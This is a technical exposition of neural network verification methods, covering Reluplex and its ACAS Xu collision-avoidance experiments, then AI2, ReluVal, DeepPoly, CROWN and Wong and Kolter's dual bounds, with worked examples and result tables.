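The simplex method works with values that violate some bounds and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, extends this approach to ReLUs by letting a unit's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input. The solver repairs the mismatch if it can, and splits on whether the unit is active or inactive only when repeated repairs have not lasted. A follow-up by the same group, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), says this lazy treatment of ReLUs made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before.

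### A pair of variables for each ReLU

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output. The letters stand for "backward-facing" and "forward-facing", because b connects the unit to the previous layer and f connects it to the next. The tableau contains only the weighted sums. A separate list records which b belongs to which f, and every f has a lower bound of 0.

A network and its property then form a single conjunction of linear constraints and ReLU pairs. The SAT engine no longer receives a disjunction for every unit, so it does no case splitting until the theory solver triggers a split.

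The simplex rules for updates, pivots and failure stay as they were. Reluplex adds four rules and replaces the one for success.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update b | b is nonbasic and the pair disagrees | sets b to the value of f |
| Update f | f is nonbasic and the pair disagrees | sets f to ReLU(b) |
| Pivot for a ReLU | b or f is basic | exchanges it with a nonbasic variable, so that an update becomes possible |
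| Split | b can still be negative or positive | creates two queries, one with b ≥ 0 and one with b ≤ 0 |
| Success | all bounds hold and all pairs agree | returns SAT |

Suppose a pair has b = −2 and f = 3. Reluplex can repair it by setting b to 3, as if the unit were active, or by setting f to 0, as if the unit were inactive. The choice is a guess about the unit's state, and later steps can overturn that guess without backtracking.

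The solver first brings all variables within their bounds and only then repairs a broken pair. If the repair pushes other variables out of bounds, the solver corrects those before it repairs the next pair. It also counts how often it has updated or pivoted each pair, and splits on the ReLU once the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues found by experiment. A threshold of zero would split on every ReLU immediately and bring back the 2^n linear problems of the plain encoding. With a very high threshold, the solver could waste time on pairs that no repair can fix.

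### A solution without a split

In the paper's small example, Katz and colleagues check whether a network can produce an output y between 0.5 and 1 from an input x between 0 and 1. They describe the network's output as always equal to its input, but their printed equations add the two hidden units instead of subtracting one from the other, so the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The example still works because |x| equals x on [0, 1].

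The tableau starts with three equations:

a₁ = −x + b₁

a₂ = x + b₂

a₃ = −f₁ − f₂ + y.

The lower and upper bounds of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 0, which forces b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Every variable starts at 0.

| Move | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 |
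| pivot a₃ with f₁, set a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not ReLU(b₁) |
| update b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 |
| pivot a₁ with x, set a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 |
| pivot a₂ with b₂, set a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The third line satisfies the linear constraints, so ordinary simplex would stop there. Reluplex needs one ReLU repair and two more pivots to reach an actual input and output of the network, and it never has to split on a ReLU.

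This run depends on a lucky pivot. In the third line, the solver could also have exchanged a₃ with f₂, which would set f₂ to 0.5. Repairing that pair means raising b₂ to 0.5. But b₂ equals −x and x cannot be negative, so simplex moves b₂ back to 0. Now b₂ and f₂ are both basic and still disagree, so neither update rule applies. The solver can then use a ReLU pivot to exchange f₂ with f₁, and set f₂ to 0, which raises f₁ to 0.5. From there, the run continues much as in the table.

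### When repairs cannot succeed

If a query has no solution, every repair breaks another constraint. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], the query could be whether f(x) − x can be at least 1/4. Simplex might begin with x = 0, b₁ = 0 and f₁ = 1/4. A repair that sets b₁ to 1/4 also moves x to 1/4, so f₁ has to rise to 1/2 to keep the difference at least 1/4. The next repair moves x to 1/2 and f₁ to 3/4. After the fourth, x is at its upper bound of 1 and f₁ is 5/4. The fifth sets b₁ to 5/4, but x cannot exceed 1, so simplex has to undo the repair.

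The count has now reached five, so Reluplex splits on the first ReLU. As in Planet's search, this split also settles the state of the second ReLU, and no further split is needed to complete the proof.

### Bound tightening and conflict analysis

The solver can work out the second ReLU's state from the first because it derives new bounds from the rows of the tableau. Suppose a row expresses a basic variable as x_i = Σ_j c_j x_j, and the variables on the right have lower bounds l_j and upper bounds u_j. Then

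x_i ≥ Σ_{c_j > 0} c_j l_j + Σ_{c_j < 0} c_j u_j,

and exchanging the l's and u's gives an upper bound. This is interval arithmetic on one row. Since pivots keep rewriting the rows, it can pass information in either direction through the network, from the inputs towards the outputs or back.

A tighter bound on b can make a ReLU stable, so that it needs no split. A positive lower bound on f also shows that the unit is active. In the printed example, exchanging a₁ with b₁ would give the row b₁ = x + a₁, which puts b₁ in [0, 1], so the first ReLU is active. Similarly, b₂ lies in [−1, 0], so the second ReLU is inactive. Tightening the bounds could therefore have turned the whole example into a linear program.

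Simplex solvers usually tighten bounds sparingly because tightening takes time. Katz and colleagues found that it was worth the time in Reluplex, where each tightened bound may remove a ReLU from the search. Their solver tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and goes through all the rows every few thousand pivots. Once it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening often fixed the states of all the others. In an ACAS Xu network, 10% is 30 units, which have only about a billion combinations of states.

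Tightening also reveals contradictions. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch of the search has no solution. Suppose this happens after eight nested splits, but the contradiction follows from the fifth split and earlier constraints. A simple search would try the other halves of the eighth, seventh and sixth splits and find the same contradiction in each. Reluplex undoes all three at once and moves on to the other half of the fifth. This conflict analysis has the same purpose as the explanations in other SMT solvers.

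Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for units that are almost stable. If b can fall only slightly below 0, say to -0.0001, the solver can raise its lower bound to 0 and treat the unit as active. Any violation the solver then finds is real, but it may miss others, as with the linear programs of Bastani and colleagues.

### Why the method is sound and complete

The current values always satisfy the equations, because updates keep the equations true and pivots only rewrite them. When the success rule applies, the values also satisfy all the bounds and ReLU pairs, so they describe an actual computation of the network that violates the property.

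If a violation exists, at least one branch of the search never ends in failure, so Reluplex cannot return UNSAT. Updates and pivots cannot exclude the violation, because they don't change any bounds. A tightened bound cannot exclude it either, because the bound follows from constraints that the violation satisfies. At a split, the violation's value of b is either at least 0 or at most 0, so at least one half still contains it. The failure rule cannot apply in that half, because the violation's existence means that some nonbasic variable can move in the right direction.

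The method is also complete, because the solver could always split on every ReLU and then run simplex with Bland's rule on each resulting linear problem. Its actual strategy also terminates, provided it chooses pivots by a rule like Bland's. Each round of bound repairs then ends after finitely many steps, and the solver repairs each ReLU only a fixed number of times before a split settles its state. These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but the implementation uses floating-point numbers, so rounding errors can affect a verdict.

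The split rule printed in 2017 changes the bounds on b but doesn't require f to match, which leaves a gap in the completeness proof. In the running example, x = 0 and f₁ = 1/4 would still satisfy every bound after the split, although they violate the ReLU in both halves. Simplex would accept these values, and the solver couldn't split on the same ReLU again. A corrected version from 2022 adds the equation f = b to the active half and sets f to 0 in the inactive half. The error may be confined to the printed rule, because the 2017 text already describes a ReLU with a known state as eliminated.

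### What was old and what was new

Reluplex took many of its techniques from earlier solvers. Its tableau with separate bounds, its updates and its pivots come from the version of simplex that SMT solvers already used. Those solvers also derived bounds from tableau rows, and SAT solvers had been undoing several decisions at once since the 1990s.

The delayed split also had a precedent in splitting on demand, a 2006 extension of DPLL(T) that lets a theory solver pass a case split to the SAT engine when it needs one. For example, if a program writes a value to position i of an array and then reads position j, the result depends on whether i equals j, and the theory solver can delay splitting on that question. Reluplex uses the same mechanism for the states of ReLUs.

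Reluplex's main novelty is how it handles a ReLU before splitting on it. It treats the ReLU as a constraint in its own right, lets the ReLU's two variables violate that constraint, and has rules for repairing them. It also uses the number of repairs to decide which ReLUs to split on. With the plain encoding, an SMT solver must choose one side of every "or" before it can return a solution, whereas Reluplex can return one while the states of many ReLUs are still undecided, as the printed example shows. Reluplex also relies heavily on bound tightening, which is less novel, but its reason for doing so is specific to ReLUs.

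The 2017 implementation combines a modified version of GLPK, the library that Planet also uses, with a new component for the ReLU rules and a simple one that manages the splits. Katz and colleagues expected similar repair rules to work for other piecewise linear layers, such as max-pooling. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, mainly added better search heuristics, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022). *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original algorithm to convolutional networks.

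### The ACAS Xu networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system developed after several midair collisions. ACAS X belongs to the next generation of these systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. The designers computed the best advice for each situation using a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions under uncertainty, and stored it in the large lookup table that the networks were meant to replace.

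The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers chose nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained a separate network for each combination of time and previous advisory. Since there are five possible advisories, this gives 45 networks.

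Each network takes the five remaining quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each advisory: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn either way (3 degrees per second). It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, about 13,000 parameters. The designers divided the system into 45 networks to make lookups faster. This also helps verification, because a verifier can check the networks separately and some properties involve only one of them.

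### The comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi on eight queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Each query asked whether one chosen output could reach a given value, and the answer was always yes. Each solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved, of 8 | Time per solved query (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |
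| Gurobi | 3 | 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly whenever it needed no case split and timed out otherwise. Katz and colleagues say the SMT solvers did poorly because they don't support ReLUs directly and because they use exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic.

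The gap is large, but the test covers only eight queries on two arbitrarily chosen networks, and each query puts just one simple condition on the output. Every query has a solution, so the test measures how quickly a solver finds a suitable input, which is where repairs help most. No query requires a proof that no such input exists, although such proofs are the main reason to use a verifier.

The other solvers also received generic encodings. The SMT solvers got an "if-then-else" statement for each ReLU, and Gurobi got an encoding with one very large constant M in place of each unit's real bounds, which makes the relaxation very loose. If M is 1,000, a relaxed ReLU with input 0 can output 500, but with real bounds of −1 and 1 it can output at most 1/2. Gurobi did much better in Ehlers's collision experiments with Planet's tighter constraints.

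So the comparison supports only the conclusion that Reluplex could handle networks of this size and solvers with a plain encoding could not. It doesn't show that Reluplex was better than a well-prepared MILP solver. It also doesn't show which features of Reluplex accounted for the result, because Reluplex used the repairs, heavy bound tightening and floating-point arithmetic together.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

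The main experiment is more informative because most of its queries have no solution. Katz and colleagues specified ten properties, some for nearly all the networks and some for only one.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Time for finished queries (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
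| 2 | In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
| 3 | If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is moving away but more slowly than the drone | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
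| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was weak left, the new advice is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9 | If the intruder is near, the advice is strong left even after weak right | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
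| 10 | For a distant intruder, the advice is clear of conflict (different network and region from property 6) | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Altogether, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on five queries. The finished queries took about ten days of computing.

The size of the input region explains much of the difference in difficulty. Properties 3 and 4 concern an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, in a sector about 7 degrees wide. They took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network, respectively. Property 1 covers a distant intruder in any direction and took 2.7 hours for each network that Reluplex finished. Property 7 covers every direction and heading, any distance up to 60,760 feet and a wide range of speeds. The bounds on the units are loose in a region that large and probably leave most of the ReLUs unstable.

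Reluplex did much less splitting than the number of ReLUs would suggest. The deepest chain of nested splits was 69, for property 8, and for property 3 the maximum depth averaged 22. A full search to depth 22 would have more than four million branches, but Reluplex made only 52,080 splits for property 3 across all 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network.

The counterexamples to property 2 were due to a problem with the property, which says that clear of conflict should never be the worst advice when the intruder is far away and slow. That seems reasonable, but the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, and all 36 networks in this test had a previous advisory other than clear of conflict. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. An explanation made after the fact is less convincing than a property that was right from the start, but this one fits the choice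 of networks.

When checking Property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this error, and the designers planned to retrain the network.

The ten properties are better evidence for Reluplex than the eight comparison queries because they include proofs and were relevant to the aircraft, but the other solvers were not run on them. The claim that Reluplex verified networks ten times larger than before also rests on a comparison with the small sigmoid networks tested with NeVer, so the improvement comes partly from the switch to ReLUs.

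Each proof also covers only one advisory at one moment, but whether two aircraft avoid a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move in response. Other researchers had already taken both into account when analysing the lookup table of a related ACAS X controller, to find regions from which no collision could occur. Katz and colleagues suggested combining that analysis with theirs.

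### Local robustness

In their last experiment, Katz and colleagues chose five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network and checked whether the advice could change if each input quantity moved by at most δ. They presumably measured δ on the network's scaled inputs, since a 0.1-foot change in distance would hardly matter. The table gives the verdict and the time in seconds.

| Input | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
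|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violated, 135 | violated, 239 | violated, 24 | robust, 609 | robust, 57 |
| 2 | robust, 5,880 | robust, 1,167 | robust, 285 | robust, 57 | robust, 5 |
| 3 | robust, 863 | robust, 436 | robust, 99 | robust, 53 | robust, 1 |
| 4 | violated, 2 | violated, 977 | violated, 1,168 | robust, 656 | robust, 7 |
| 5 | robust, 14,560 | robust, 4,344 | robust, 1,331 | robust, 221 | robust, 6 |

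Reluplex finished all 25 queries, producing 19 proofs and finding six violations. For inputs 1 and 4, the smallest δ at which the advice can change lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and further queries could narrow this range by repeated halving. Each proof covers every point in its region, unlike DLV's safe verdicts.

Proofs take much longer as the region grows. For input 5, a tenfold increase in δ raised the time from 6 seconds to about four hours. No violation took longer than 20 minutes to find. Researchers already had fast methods for finding adversarial examples, so the proofs are the more useful part of the table. *DeepSafe* (2017), a data-driven method for checking robustness, used Reluplex for its proofs, although it could work with any verifier.

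Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once. They put two copies of a network side by side, required their inputs to differ by at most δ, and checked whether any output could differ by more than ε. This doubles the number of ReLUs, to 600 for an ACAS Xu network, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region that would keep the bounds tight. They succeeded only on small networks.

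## AI2, ReluVal and DeepPoly: verification by abstract interpretation

Reluplex needed hours for some proofs about networks with 300 ReLUs, while image networks can have tens of thousands. In 2018 and 2019, several groups returned to interval arithmetic, which is much faster but too loose for most properties because it ignores how units depend on one another. AI2, ReluVal and DeepPoly each track some of these dependencies in different ways.

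### Zonotopes

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) lets the user choose the enclosing shape. Boxes take the least computation and general polyhedra are the most precise, but polyhedra took several days on the smallest test networks, which had 60 units. Most of the experiments therefore use *zonotopes*, a restricted kind of polyhedron.

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which can vary between −1 and 1. In an example from Gehr and colleagues, two values are

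x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂

x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

The expressions for x₁ and x₂ both contain ε₁, so the two values tend to rise and fall together. An affine layer computes weighted sums and adds biases, which takes only ordinary algebra and loses no precision. For example, 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which lies in [−2, 2]. A box would record only that x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], which gives the looser bound [−3, 3].

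A ReLU is harder to handle because it can turn a zonotope into a shape that isn't a zonotope. AI2 cuts the zonotope where the ReLU's input is 0, sets that coordinate to 0 in the negative part, and encloses both parts in a new zonotope. Cutting and joining can both add points that no input produces.

The same group's next tool, DeepZ, has a rule designed for ReLUs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. If the input z of an unstable ReLU lies in [l, u], DeepZ encloses the output y between two parallel lines:

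λz ≤ y ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l).

The upper line is the sloping side of Planet's triangle, and the lower one runs parallel to it through the origin. A new noise term represents the position between the lines.

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], both ReLUs have λ = 1/2. Their outputs become

a = x/2 + (1 + ε₁)/4

b = −x/2 + (1 + ε₂)/4.

In a − b − x, the x terms cancel, leaving (ε₁ − ε₂)/4. The difference f(x) − x therefore lies in [−1/2, 1/2]. Planet's linear program gave the same bounds, but this calculation needs only a few additions.

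AI2 can also keep several zonotopes instead of joining them. In the running example, two are enough to prove the property, one for x ≥ 0 and one for x ≤ 0, as in a case split. To stop the number of zonotopes from doubling at every ReLU, the user sets a maximum, and AI2 merges those with the closest centres when there are too many. As *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) points out, this leaves the user with many domains to choose from.

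### AI2's experiments

Gehr and colleagues tested whether brightening an image could change its label. Every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ could be brightened to any value up to 1, independently of the others, and the darker pixels stayed fixed. Ten images and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties per network.

The largest fully connected MNIST network had nine layers of 200 ReLUs. AI2 proved 11 of its 60 properties with boxes, 43 with single zonotopes, and 45 with sets of up to 64 zonotopes. Reluplex proved none within its limit of one hour per property, though it did find some counterexamples, which AI2 doesn't search for. On the network with six layers of 200 ReLUs, AI2 proved 57 properties and Reluplex proved 3. AI2 took at most a few minutes per property. But on networks with up to 600 units, the two tools proved roughly the same properties, and Reluplex typically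 finished within minutes.

AI2 also handled convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support. The larger network had about 53,000 units, and AI2 checked each of its properties within an hour. Only bright pixels could change in these tests, so the results don't show how well AI2 would do if every pixel could change.

Gehr and colleagues then used AI2 to compare training methods meant to protect against adversarial examples. For 20 images, they measured how far they could move each one in the direction of a standard attack while proving that its label stayed the same. The average was 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for the best of three defences. Since AI2 is incomplete, these distances are lower bounds, and part of the difference could arise because the defended network is easier to analyse rather than more robust.

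### ReluVal: symbolic intervals and input splitting

Unlike AI2, ReluVal is designed to either prove or disprove a property. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) replace each unit's constant bounds with two linear expressions in the network's inputs.

In ReluVal's example, the inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Two hidden ReLUs receive 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first ReLU's value minus the second's. The property to verify is that the output is at most 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too loose to prove it. Both ReLUs are always active on these inputs, so ReluVal keeps the expressions and subtracts them to get x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16].

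If a ReLU is unstable, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 and, if the upper expression can be negative, replaces the upper expression with its largest value. In the running example both ReLUs are unstable, so their outputs become the plain intervals [0, 1]. The bounds on f(x) − x are then [−2, 2], no better than with interval arithmetic.

ReluVal tightens its bounds by cutting the input region in half and analysing each half separately. In the running example, one cut is enough because the midpoint is 0, where both ReLUs change state, so both are stable in each half. If the range were not centred on 0, only the piece with 0 in its interior would have loose bounds. Those bounds would be plus and minus the width of the piece, so each cut through it would halve the error.

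Wang and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network, the overestimate shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces. ReluVal chooses which input to cut by multiplying the width of each input's range by a bound on how strongly that input affects the output. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each piece to look for a counterexample.

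With enough cuts, this method proves any property that holds with some margin. If the output clearly crosses the threshold at some point, it also crosses it in a small region around that point, so the method eventually tests a midpoint in that region and finds the violation. The search can run forever only if the network's output just touches the threshold, as with NeVer. ReluVal is therefore complete except in this case, although in practice it stops at a preset limit and reports a timeout.

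The number of pieces is a more serious problem. Halving every side of a box produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2^784 for an MNIST image.

### ReluVal against Reluplex on ACAS Xu

Wang and colleagues ran both tools on Reluplex's ten properties. The table gives the total time for all the networks tested on each one.

| Property | Reluplex (s) | ReluVal (s) | Speed-up |
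|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 4 | 13,920 | 442 | 32 |
| 5 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9 |
| 8 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |

ReluVal was faster on every property and finished property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. Wang and colleagues also tested five new properties and put the average speed-up at 200. That average is not very informative, because the individual speed-ups range from 1 to 24,580, with a median of 107. The total time for all 15 properties fell by a factor of only about 8.5, and would have fallen somewhat more if Reluplex had been allowed to finish. Property 2 took up two-thirds of ReluVal's time. Nearly all the networks violate it, and ReluVal finds a violation only when a midpoint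 happens to violate the property, which may explain why it took so long.

The comparison also favours ReluVal because ReluVal analyses many pieces in parallel on several processor cores, which is difficult for a solver like Reluplex. However, ReluVal rounds its bounds outwards to allow for floating-point errors. Wang and colleagues excluded two networks from the test of property 2 because rounding had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples for them.

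Compared with plain intervals, symbolic expressions reduced the average number of successive cuts by up to 49% and the running time by up to 99.99%. The running time fell by more because each extra level of cutting can double the number of pieces.

Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for adversarial examples, on 40 ACAS Xu cases known to contain violations. The attack found violations in 6 cases when started from 10 random inputs and in 24 when started from 50. ReluVal found violations in all 40. This result may partly reflect how the team selected the cases, but the attack's failures show that an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of safety, even for a network with only five input variables.

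On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by up to 1, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255. The number fell to 721 for changes of up to 2, and to almost none for changes of up to 5.

### DeepPoly and CROWN: linear bounds and back-substitution

Most of ReluVal's error comes from discarding its expressions at unstable ReLUs. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which keeps linear bounds at these ReLUs instead. For each unit, DeepPoly stores constant lower and upper bounds, along with linear lower and upper bounds written in terms of earlier units.

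For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly's linear upper bound is the upper side of Planet's triangle. The triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, but DeepPoly keeps only one. If it kept both, a sum of p ReLUs would have 2^p possible lower bounds, and the number would grow further in later layers. DeepPoly keeps the side that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower bounds, which is y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and y ≥ z otherwise.

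To find the constant bounds, DeepPoly uses *back-substitution*. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and the sum

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Each ReLU's input lies in [−2, 2], so its output is at most 2, which gives s ≤ 4. DeepPoly instead substitutes the linear upper bound of each ReLU, half its input plus 1:

s ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the bound improves from 4 to 3, although the true maximum is 2. In a deeper network, DeepPoly repeats the substitution layer by layer until only inputs remain. To compute an upper bound, it uses a unit's upper bound if the unit's coefficient is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative.

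To check robustness, DeepPoly applies the same procedure to the difference between two labels' scores. In the complete version of this example, subtracting the scores' separate constant bounds gives a range of −1 to 5.5 for the difference. Back-substitution narrows the range to 1 to 4, which proves that the label cannot change, because the difference is always positive.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) independently reached almost the same bounds in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They published their method, CROWN, two months before DeepPoly and described the calculation with matrices rather than abstract interpretation. Both methods use the same rule to choose the lower side of the triangle, except when the two areas are equal, in which case CROWN chooses y ≥ z and DeepPoly chooses y ≥ 0. For m layers of n units, the running time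 grows like m²n³, so doubling the width of every layer makes the analysis about eight times slower.

### Why the slope matters

The two lower sides of the triangle have slopes 0 and 1. Any line y = αz with α between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz for every z.

In the running example, the second ReLU has input −x, so its output b satisfies b ≥ −αx. Together with the upper bound a ≤ (1 + x)/2 for the first ReLU, this gives

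f(x) − x ≤ (1 + x)/2 + αx − x = 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x.

For x in [−1, 1], the right side is at most 1/2 + |α − 1/2|. DeepPoly uses α = 0 and CROWN uses α = 1, and both get an upper bound of 1. With α = 1/2, the x term cancels and the bound is 1/2. The lower bounds are the negatives of these.

| Method | Bounds on f(x) − x |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, or ReluVal without splitting | [−2, 2] |
| DeepPoly or CROWN, with slope 0 or 1 | [−1, 1] |
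| Linear bounds with slope 1/2 | [−1/2, 1/2] |
| DeepZ's zonotopes | [−1/2, 1/2] |
| Planet's linear program | [−1/2, 1/2] |
| ReluVal after one split at 0 | [0, 0] |

The rule of choosing the smaller area fails here because it is applied to each ReLU separately, while the final bound depends on how the errors combine. A fixed slope of 1/2 would not solve the problem either. For example, it could not prove that ReLU(x) is never negative, because it would give a lower bound of −1/2, whereas slope 0 would give a lower bound of 0.

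A verifier can instead improve the slopes by gradient descent, as training improves a network's weights. In the running example with α = 1, the bound is loosest at x = 1, and lowering α by 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.1. Repeating this step leads to α = 1/2. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop when the bound is tight enough or time runs out.

### The dual linear program

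Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), which predates DeepPoly and CROWN, explains why the best slope gives the same bounds as the linear program. It starts from the same kind of linear program as Planet. Solving this program for every image and every wrong label would have taken too long, so Wong and Kolter used its *dual*.

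Solving the dual of a linear program means finding the best bound that follows from adding up multiples of its constraints. Any allowed choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the optimum of the original program. In the running example, the constraints on b include b ≥ 0 and b ≥ −x. Multiplying the first by 1 − α and the second by α, then adding them, gives b ≥ −αx. The slope α is therefore one of the dual program's variables. Slopes of 0 and 1 are allowed, but 1/2 gives the best bound.

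Wong and Kolter show that a single backward pass through the network computes such a bound. The pass starts with the coefficients of the outputs in the expression to be bounded and multiplies them by each layer's weights, from the last layer to the first. At an active ReLU the coefficient stays the same, and at an inactive one it becomes 0. At an unstable ReLU, the pass multiplies the coefficient by u/(u − l) or by α, depending on the coefficient's sign. When the pass reaches the inputs, their ranges and the constant terms collected along the way give the bound. The arithmetic is the same as in back-substitution and almost the same as in backpropagation. The pass needs l and u for every hidden ReLU, which the same method computes one layer at a time.

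Wong and Kolter noted that optimising α would improve the bound, but they fixed α at u/(u − l) for speed. This choice gives the same parallel lines as DeepZ, and it happens to be the best slope in the running example.

They mainly wanted to train networks that are easier to verify. Because the bound depends on the weights through a simple calculation, they could include the bound in the training objective. For one convolutional MNIST network, they proved that changing every pixel by up to 0.1 could not raise the test error above 5.8%. The best comparable guarantee at the time was a test error of at most 35%, for a smaller kind of network.

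With l and u fixed, no choice of slopes can give a better bound than the linear program, so proving the property in the running example still requires a split or tighter bounds on the ReLUs' inputs.

### Results on larger networks

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ on the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out those the network misclassified. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to ε. The table gives the share of images proved robust and, where they report it, the average or maximum time per image.

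| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23%, up to 35 s | 80%, up to 15 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37%, 17 s | 43%, 88 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s |
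| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33%, 46 s | 40%, 331 s |

DeepPoly usually proved more than DeepZ and was also faster on fully connected networks. It was slower on convolutional networks because DeepZ makes better use of their many zero weights. Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly was always more precise on their benchmarks, but the fourth row of the table contradicts this. DeepZ can be more precise, as in the running example, where its bounds are half as wide as DeepPoly's.

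The convolutional networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation during training to make networks easier to verify. The 97% result for 88,500 units is therefore weak evidence about ordinary networks of that size.

The sigmoid result is a large advance on the SMT methods that followed NeVer. DeepPoly encloses the curve between two straight lines instead of covering it with boxes. If the input range includes 0, the lower line starts at the curve's left end and the upper line ends at its right end. Each line's slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. The curve is at least that steep everywhere in the range, so it stays between the two lines.

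DeepPoly also produced the first proof about rotated images that accounts for how software interpolates between pixels. The proof covers one image of the digit 3, with every pixel changed by up to 0.001 and the result rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all these images was far too loose, so Singh and colleagues divided the angles into 220 ranges, and each range into 300 parts to calculate the range's box more precisely. The whole proof took about eight minutes.

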